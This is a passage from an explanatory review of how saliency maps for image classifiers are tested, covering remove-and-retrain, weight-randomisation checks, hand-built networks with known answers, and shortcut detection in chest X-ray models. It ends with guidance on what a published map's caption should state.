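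The most damaging result for remove-and-retrain concerns the shape of the masks. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2026) blurred maps from several methods. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the classifier, yet it improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons. It also improved the score in 78 of 81 comparisons on a variant of the test that Rong and colleagues designed to hide the mask's shape.

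Song and colleagues trace this to a bias toward solid patches. On photographs of 200 bird species, they deleted half of each image in two ways that depended on neither the bird nor the classifier. New networks were 71.0% accurate when the deleted pixels were scattered, but 28.2% accurate when they formed a single random rectangle. As in the inpainting test, scattered gaps are easier to fill in from their surroundings.

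Phang and colleagues observed that their agnostic masks were generally more contiguous than the fixed ones, so shape alone could account for some of the agnostic masker's advantage under retraining. Repeating the test with the fixed masks blurred until both sets were equally smooth would show how much of the advantage comes from shape.

Song and colleagues also prove that a map can improve its score while losing all information about the model. In their example, the label equals the first of two random bits. One map marks whichever bit a particular model treats as important, which is sometimes the second. Another map marks the first bit for every model, and it scores higher because removing that bit destroys all the evidence. They present this as a failure of the test. It is a failure if the map is meant to explain a model, but a classifier-agnostic map should mark the evidence regardless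 of the model, as the higher-scoring map does.

### Scrambling the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) argue that everything a network has learned is in its weights, so a map that stays the same when the weights change can't be showing what the network learned. Their test replaces trained weights with random ones and compares the new map with the original. It randomizes either layer after layer until no trained weights are left, or one layer at a time while the others keep their trained weights. For the linear model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is (w₁, w₂), so new weights always produce a new map. A second test compares maps from a normal network with maps from one trained on shuffled labels.

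Some popular methods failed. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, lists guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM among the methods whose maps didn't depend on the weights or the training data.

Both of Phang and colleagues' maskers passed. Their maps became less similar to the originals as more of the classifier's layers were randomized. With shuffled labels, the correlation between the old and new pixel rankings was between −0.07 and 0.04 for the fixed masker and about 0.13 for the agnostic one.

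It isn't surprising that the maskers passed, since they take the classifier's activations as input and random weights turn those activations into noise. A masker that had learned only to outline foreground objects would pass for the same reason, even if the classifier ignored those objects. Sensitivity to the weights doesn't make a map correct. For the linear model with weights (3, 0), a method that swapped the two scores would mark only the feature the model ignores, but it would still pass because its maps change whenever the weights do.

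A map can also fail the test for the wrong reason. A classifier-agnostic map should stay the same when someone replaces the deployed classifier, so a masker with its own separate encoder ought to fail. Żołna and colleagues trained such a masker, and its map would not change if someone scrambled the classifier afterwards. Dabkowski and Gal's masker for AlexNet also runs without access to AlexNet, so its map would not change with new AlexNet weights until someone retrained the masker.

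Replacing one trained classifier with another that uses different evidence would be more informative. If f′ replaces f on the two-copies images, a fixed-classifier map should move from left to right and an agnostic map should stay put. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes a similar experiment, in which each image contains several objects and one network is trained to recognise the shape and another to recognise the digit. The maps highlighted the object that determined each network's label. Guided backpropagation passed this version, and the paper concludes that the results of the original test depend on the task and the data.

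### Networks with a known answer

All of these tests are indirect because nobody knows what a trained network uses. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) avoid this problem in *AttributionLab* by building a network and choosing every weight by hand.

Their main network finds the most common colour among several coloured patches on a plain background. It first recognises exact numbers. One small circuit outputs 1 if a whole number is greater than 4 and 0 otherwise, and another does the same for 5. Subtracting the second output from the first gives 1 only when the number is exactly 5. To recognise a colour, the network uses three such detectors, one each for red, green and blue. It adds their outputs, subtracts 2 and sets anything negative to zero, so the result is 1 only if all three match. Later layers count the matching pixels. The network has 17 layers and about 675,000 weights, similar in size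 to a small trained classifier.

The design determines the correct map. Every pixel in a patch of the chosen colour counts equally in its favour, every pixel in the other patches counts against it, and the background has no effect. Zhang and colleagues score each method by how well it recovers this map.

Designing the data provides a correct answer for classifier-agnostic saliency, but they had to design the weights as well to provide one for fixed-classifier saliency. In one of their experiments, they trained an ordinary network on images with informative objects both in the centre and at the edge. It reached 100% accuracy on its training images while ignoring the central objects, so a map that marked everything informative would have been wrong about that network.

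The results depended heavily on settings that users often leave at their defaults. Integrated gradients passed with the true background colour, a very dark grey, as its baseline and failed with black. Grad-CAM found most of the pixels that supported the label but blurred their edges. The optimised fixed-area masks described earlier also found most of these pixels but included many that didn't contribute.

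Zhang and colleagues then used the known answers to check other tests. They ranked the saliency methods by their true accuracy and compared this with the ranking each test produced. They did this for the plain network and for a version with extra random connections that respond only to unfamiliar colours, as a trained network might respond to unfamiliar images. A correlation of 1 would mean that the test ranked the methods perfectly:

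| Test | Plain network | Network that reacts to unfamiliar colours |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion (restore the top-ranked pixels first) | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion (remove the top-ranked pixels first) | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-N (compare scores with the effect of removing random groups of pixels) | 0.81 | 0.65 |

All three tests run the original network, so they measure the right thing for a fixed-classifier map. But their rankings of the methods became less reliable once the network could react to unfamiliar inputs, and the insertion test became useless.

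Zhang and colleagues caution that their network doesn't fully resemble a trained one, and they treat a pass as a minimum requirement. A method that recovers colour counts could still fail on a network that recognises dogs. Their approach would still suit the dispute over maskers well. Someone could build two networks by hand, one that counts colours only in the left half of an image and the other only in the right half, and train both kinds of masker on them. They would then know the correct map for each network and for the pair, so they could score each masker against the notion it is meant to capture in a single experiment.

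## Which conclusions each kind of map supports

Consider again the hospital that scans its sickest patients on a machine that prints a marker in the corner of each image. Suppose every sick patient's chest X-ray shows both the marker and a lesion in one lung, and every healthy patient's X-ray shows neither. At least three classifiers can label these X-rays equally well, and they differ only when someone edits an image. The first four rows of the table give the probability of illness that each classifier returns for a sick patient. The last two rows give the maps:

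| | Uses only the marker | Uses only the lesion | Accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original X-ray | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Lesion erased | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Marker erased | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Both erased | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Fixed-classifier map (smallest destroying region) | marker | lesion | both |
| Classifier-agnostic map | both | both | both |

Suppose the hospital uses the first classifier. The fixed-classifier map correctly highlights only the marker. The agnostic map is also correct in highlighting both regions, but it is the same in all three columns, so it cannot show that this classifier ignores the lesion.

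### Why the classifier gave this output

Answering this question requires the fixed-classifier map. The agnostic map would suggest that the classifier had found the lesion, even though the classifier would have returned 0.95 with no lesion there.

Even a correct explanation doesn't show that the output is right. Hospitals often display a map next to each prediction in the hope that doctors will notice when the classifier relies on the wrong part of the image. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026), Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria tested whether this could work. They trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), then examined 303,768 decisions per network on X-rays from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. They scored each map by dividing the share of its saliency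 that fell on the chest by the chest's share of the image. A score of 1 means that saliency is equally concentrated on the chest and the rest of the image.

Depending on the network and the site, 47% to 66% of the networks' findings were wrong. The convolutional network's maps had median scores between 1.55 and 1.67 for both correct and wrong findings. If the score revealed errors, a randomly chosen correct finding would usually score higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. At the NIH, this happened 48% of the time for the convolutional network and 52% for the transformer, close to the 50% expected by chance. The networks' own confidence was better at separating correct findings from wrong ones, at 65% and 66%.

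In Hanoi, the convolutional network's score became somewhat informative, at 62%. But adding it to an error detector tuned at the NIH made the detector worse in Hanoi, because at the NIH the findings whose maps were most concentrated on the chest had been wrong slightly more often. Chapagai and colleagues think much of this reversal came from the mix of findings at each site. Some of the NIH findings counted as wrong may also have been right, since the NIH labels come from an automated reading of reports.

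A confident false alarm usually comes from something in the chest that resembles the illness, so its map looks as sensible as the map for a correct finding. The maps passed the test of scrambling the network's weights, so they did depend on what the networks had learned, but they still weren't useful for catching mistakes.

### Whether it relies on a shortcut

The paper on *RoentMod*, a model that edits chest X-rays, describes how markers become shortcuts. Hospitals, and departments within them, differ in how their images look and in how many of their patients are ill, so anything that identifies the department helps to predict the illness.

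A fixed-classifier map can identify a suspected shortcut, and editing the image can then confirm it. The best-known case in radiology is from DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Like the developers of several published COVID-19 detectors, they trained networks on data in which all the positive X-rays came from one source and all the negative ones from another, so any systematic difference between the sources predicted the label. The networks did very well on new X-rays from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from a hospital system in Spain.

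The saliency maps sometimes marked the lungs, but they also frequently marked the letters that label the patient's left or right side, arrows, and the edges of the image. DeGrave and colleagues then swapped the letters between a positive and a negative X-ray. The swap divided the predicted odds of COVID-19 by about 280 for the positive image and multiplied them by about a million for the negative one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None had as large an effect on the positive image, and only four did on the negative one. This is strong evidence that the classifier relied on the letters, although a single pair of images can't show how large the effect is on average.

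DeGrave and colleagues also trained a pair of networks to turn negative X-rays into convincing positive ones and vice versa. These networks changed the opacity of the lungs, which is a real sign of the disease, but also added or removed letters and changed the borders. The researchers expected this method to find more features than a saliency map, because its training rewards finding everything that distinguishes the two groups. It therefore gives much the same information as a classifier-agnostic map. In the hospital example, it would change both the lesion and the marker.

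The classifiers reliably gave the altered X-rays the new label, so they must use some of the features that changed. But several features changed at once, so only the swap could show that the letters mattered. An agnostic map is useful as a list of possible shortcuts to check, and researchers can make one before choosing a classifier.

Testing at another hospital doesn't replace such checks. DeGrave and colleagues found that their networks used the position of the patient's shoulders, a clue that worked in both of their datasets. Some of the performance that remained in the test on Spanish data may therefore have come from shortcuts too.

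Attention maps need the same kind of confirmation. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) studied a transformer's attention heads, the components that determine how much information it takes from each image patch. One head concentrated on the text in the top left corner in 62% of 200 chest X-rays. When they replaced the text with plausible tissue, the head's attention to the lungs rose by half in those images and stayed the same in the rest.

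They then disabled the same head in a classifier of lung conditions. Its answer changed for 4.9% of the images in which the head had concentrated on the corner and for 5.2% of the others. With two more heads also disabled, the figures were 9.8% and 11.7%. Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that the classifier stores the information from the text in many places, so removing a few heads doesn't remove it. The same results would also occur if the classifier's answer hardly depended on the text. Their experiment with the text measured the head's attention, not the classifier's answer. Erasing the text and recording the answer, with random patches as a control, would help distinguish the two explanations.

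A sensible-looking map also does not prove that a classifier avoids shortcuts. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drain into the chest. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026) cites a finding by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues that a network for detecting collapsed lungs had an AUC of 0.940 on X-rays with drains and 0.770 on those without. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Because the drain is in the chest, a coarse map that marks it can look reasonable.

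A classifier can also use the wrong feature of the right region. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) trained networks to detect glaucoma from photographs of the retina. Doctors compare the size of the optic disc with that of the cup inside it, because the size of the disc alone doesn't indicate glaucoma. They gave one network images with everything except the disc blacked out. When they slightly enlarged the visible area in the glaucoma images, the network's AUC rose to 1.0, so it was sensitive to the size of that area. A map that marked the disc could not have revealed this. They also point out that a network could recognise a scanner by its noise, which covers the whole image and leaves no particular region to mark.

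### Where in the image the evidence lies

For this question, the agnostic map is the right one, since the fixed-classifier map for the hospital's classifier leaves the lesion blank.

An experiment on chest X-rays by Sourget and colleagues separates this question from the previous two. They trained separate networks on five versions of 93,203 images from PadChest, a Spanish collection: the whole image, the image without the lungs, the image without the whole box around the lungs, only the lungs, and only the box. When they tested each network on new images of the version it was trained on, every AUC for effusion, or fluid around the lungs, was between 0.85 and 0.93. Even with the whole box removed, the AUC for pneumonia was 0.74. A simple model given only the patient's year of birth, sex and the direction of the X-ray reached 0.72 for effusion and 0.60 for pneumonia.

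The area outside the lungs therefore contains a lot of evidence about the label, and a classifier-agnostic map should mark it. This result doesn't show what a network trained on whole images uses, which Sourget and colleagues tested separately. For all five conditions they studied, such a network did better on images without the lungs than on images of the lungs alone. This suggests that it relies heavily on the surroundings, though not conclusively, because it wasn't trained on images with large black areas, and these may have affected its performance more on one kind of image than on the other.

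However, "evidence" here means anything that predicts the label in this dataset. A radiologist in training found only two of the 35 cases of the conditions in images without the lungs, so most of what the networks used was invisible or meaningless to him. The networks trained without the box also did little better than guessing on whole X-rays from the NIH, with AUCs of 0.52 to 0.58. Some of that drop may come from the switch to whole images, but networks trained on whole images did poorly there too, with AUCs of 0.56 to 0.72.

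A doctor can therefore use an agnostic map to decide where to look, but needs medical knowledge to tell the lesion from the marker.

### What the data show about the world

Researchers sometimes train a model to learn about its subject, such as which genes affect a drug response. Chen and colleagues had this purpose in mind when they recommended using Shapley values that are true to the data in biology and values that are true to the model for loan applicants. The X-ray example shows how their choice differs from the choice between a fixed-classifier map and an agnostic map.

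Take a simplified classifier whose output is just the strength of the marker. Measure the marker and the lesion on scales with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and let both equal 1 in this X-ray. Suppose that their correlation is 0.8 instead of perfect. The interventional values, which are true to the model, give the marker 1 and the lesion 0. For the observational values, which are true to the data, the order in which the calculation reveals the two features matters:

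- If the marker comes first, the expected output rises from 0 to 1, and the lesion adds nothing.
- If the lesion comes first, the expected output rises to 0.8, and the marker adds the remaining 0.2.

Averaging the two orders gives the marker 0.6 and the lesion 0.4, so the result marks both regions, as an agnostic map does. But both of Chen and colleagues' options explain one trained model. If the hospital switched to a classifier that uses only the lesion, the two values would swap, while an agnostic map would stay the same.

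Their gene experiment also shows that researchers can change the model instead of the explanation. They first used a Lasso regression, which tends to pick one gene from a group of correlated genes and drop the rest. They then tried an Elastic Net, which spreads its weight over the whole group. The interventional values for the Elastic Net recovered about as many of the true genes as the observational values for the Lasso. Preparing the observational calculation took six hours on a laptop, while fitting the Elastic Net took seconds. So a map that is true to the model can help with discovery if the model uses all the correlated evidence.

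Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference with Interpretable Machine Learning*, argue that much of the confusion comes from mixing up two goals. An auditor examines a model to find its faults and distrusts it from the start. A scientist uses a model to learn about the thing it predicts, and has to trust it. They say that scientists should rely on a model only after several rounds of auditing, and they set out five steps for drawing conclusions from it:

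1. State the question as a quantity that involves the features and the label.
2. Check that the best possible predictor could answer it, given some knowledge of how the features are distributed.
3. Define a calculation that gives the right answer for the best predictor and nearly the right answer for a model close to it.
4. Carry out the calculation on realistic data.
5. Estimate the uncertainty that comes from both the model and the limited data.

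They illustrate the steps with a researcher who wants to know how Portuguese students' grades in their own language relate to their grades in mathematics. Her neural network predicts the mathematics grade from everything known about a student. She averages its predictions over all students with the same Portuguese grade. The averages are reliable for Portuguese grades between 8 and 17 out of 20, but uncertain outside that range, where there are few students. Her uncertainty estimate relies on the untestable assumption that the training method would produce the best predictor on average.

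For the hospital's classifier, the same calculation gives an average output of 0.95 over all X-rays with a lesion. An auditor could correctly conclude from this that the lesion is associated with the illness in the hospital's data. It would be wrong to conclude that the classifier uses the lesion, because the classifier ignores it.

A mask-based map of one classifier has the opposite limitation, because it depends on images that never occur in this hospital, such as an X-ray with a lesion but no marker. The three classifiers in the first table fit the real data equally well but disagree about these images, so the data can't show which is right. Freiesleben and colleagues accept unrealistic inputs for an audit but not for scientific conclusions. Training new classifiers on X-rays with a fixed region removed avoids this problem, because it measures how well the rest of the image predicts the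 label.

Two limits apply to every map discussed here. First, a model trained only to predict can reveal associations but generally not causes. For example, the marker predicts the illness, but removing it from the machine would not make anyone healthier. Second, scientific questions are about things like lesions, while the classifier takes in pixels. Freiesleben and colleagues regard translating between the two as an open problem.

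### Importance scores without access to the model

Chen and colleagues' calculations require running the model. *ExplainerPFN* describes a method that uses only a table of inputs and the model's predictions for them. Its developers created many artificial datasets, trained a small neural network on each and calculated that network's Shapley values. They then trained their own model to estimate these values from the inputs and predictions alone.

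They tested it on 11 real datasets by comparing its estimates with the actual Shapley values of a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. The correlation ranged from 0.098 to 0.897 for random forests and from 0.058 to 0.880 for neural networks. Some of the estimates are very good, but a user who can't run the model has no direct way to check whether theirs is.

The X-rays in the hospital example could be turned into a table with one column for the marker and another for the lesion. The three classifiers make the same predictions for every patient, so the method receives the same information about all three and must give the same scores for each. If it splits the credit equally between the marker and the lesion, it is wrong about the two classifiers that use only one of them. If it gives all the credit to the marker, it is right about the classifier that uses only the marker,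 but only by coincidence.

The scores could be more informative about the model if the two features did not always occur together. For example, if a few patients had the marker but no lesion, the classifier's predictions for them would show which feature it uses, and the method could in principle detect this. Its scores can therefore describe a model to the extent that the available data reveal what the model does. Beyond that, they describe what a typical model from the method's artificial training would do. The developers acknowledge this and do not aim to recover the Shapley values of any specific model. They recommend the method mainly for deciding what to investigate first, and warn against using it as proof that a model is fair or complies with the rules.

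### Whether the answer would survive retraining

Suppose the hospital trains its classifier ten times from different starting weights, and seven of the classifiers use the marker while three use the lesion. A map of the current classifier can't show that the next one might use something else. The agnostic map would stay the same, but that doesn't mean the explanation of the next diagnosis will. The count of seven and three is more useful, and the hospital can get it by examining a stated set of accurate models.

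The count applies only to the data and training method used to produce it. If the hospital replaces the machine and the marker disappears, a classifier that uses only the marker will no longer be accurate, so it will drop out of the set. The agnostic map will also change, because the marker will no longer predict anything.

Whether retraining starts from scratch also matters. Muhumuza and Kalenzi retrained every layer of their transformer on chest X-rays, starting from its existing weights. Afterward, the head still concentrated on the corner in 121 of the 123 images where it had done so before. Classifiers that start from the same weights may therefore agree more than classifiers trained from scratch, and their agreement would be weaker evidence that a new classifier will behave the same way.

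A classifier's maps can change even when it isn't retrained. When Chapagai and colleagues moved their convolutional network from NIH images to Stanford images, its maps became less concentrated on the chest for five of the six findings they could compare. A hospital that wants to know whether an explanation will hold at another site needs to test it on images from that site.

### What a published map should state

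Elisha and colleagues warn that users may misread a map if they don't know which question it answers. Anyone who publishes a saliency map should therefore state three things alongside it:

- **The classifier or set of classifiers.** For a single classifier, this means the exact version. For a set, it means the types of model, the training data, the accuracy required for membership and the way of combining the maps. A map for "any classifier" should say whether this includes classifiers trained on the damaged images.
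- **The masking rule.** This covers whether the method keeps or deletes the marked region, what it puts in place of the deleted pixels, and how it decides where the region ends. A method that doesn't use masks should state its equivalent choices, such as the baseline for integrated gradients.
- **The test passed.** The publisher should name the test, the images used and the result for a control such as random patches of the same size. The test also has to suit the claim, since a good match with a doctor's outline doesn't show what a classifier uses.

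A caption for the hospital's map might read as follows, with invented figures: "This map is for version 3 of the classifier, trained on X-rays from this hospital. It marks the smallest region that must be blurred to lower the classifier's probability of illness below 0.5. In tests on 200 new X-rays of sick patients, blurring the marked region lowered the probability below 0.5 in 188 cases, and blurring a random patch of the same size did so in 6." A doctor who read this caption would know that the unmarked parts of the lung were not necessarily healthy.
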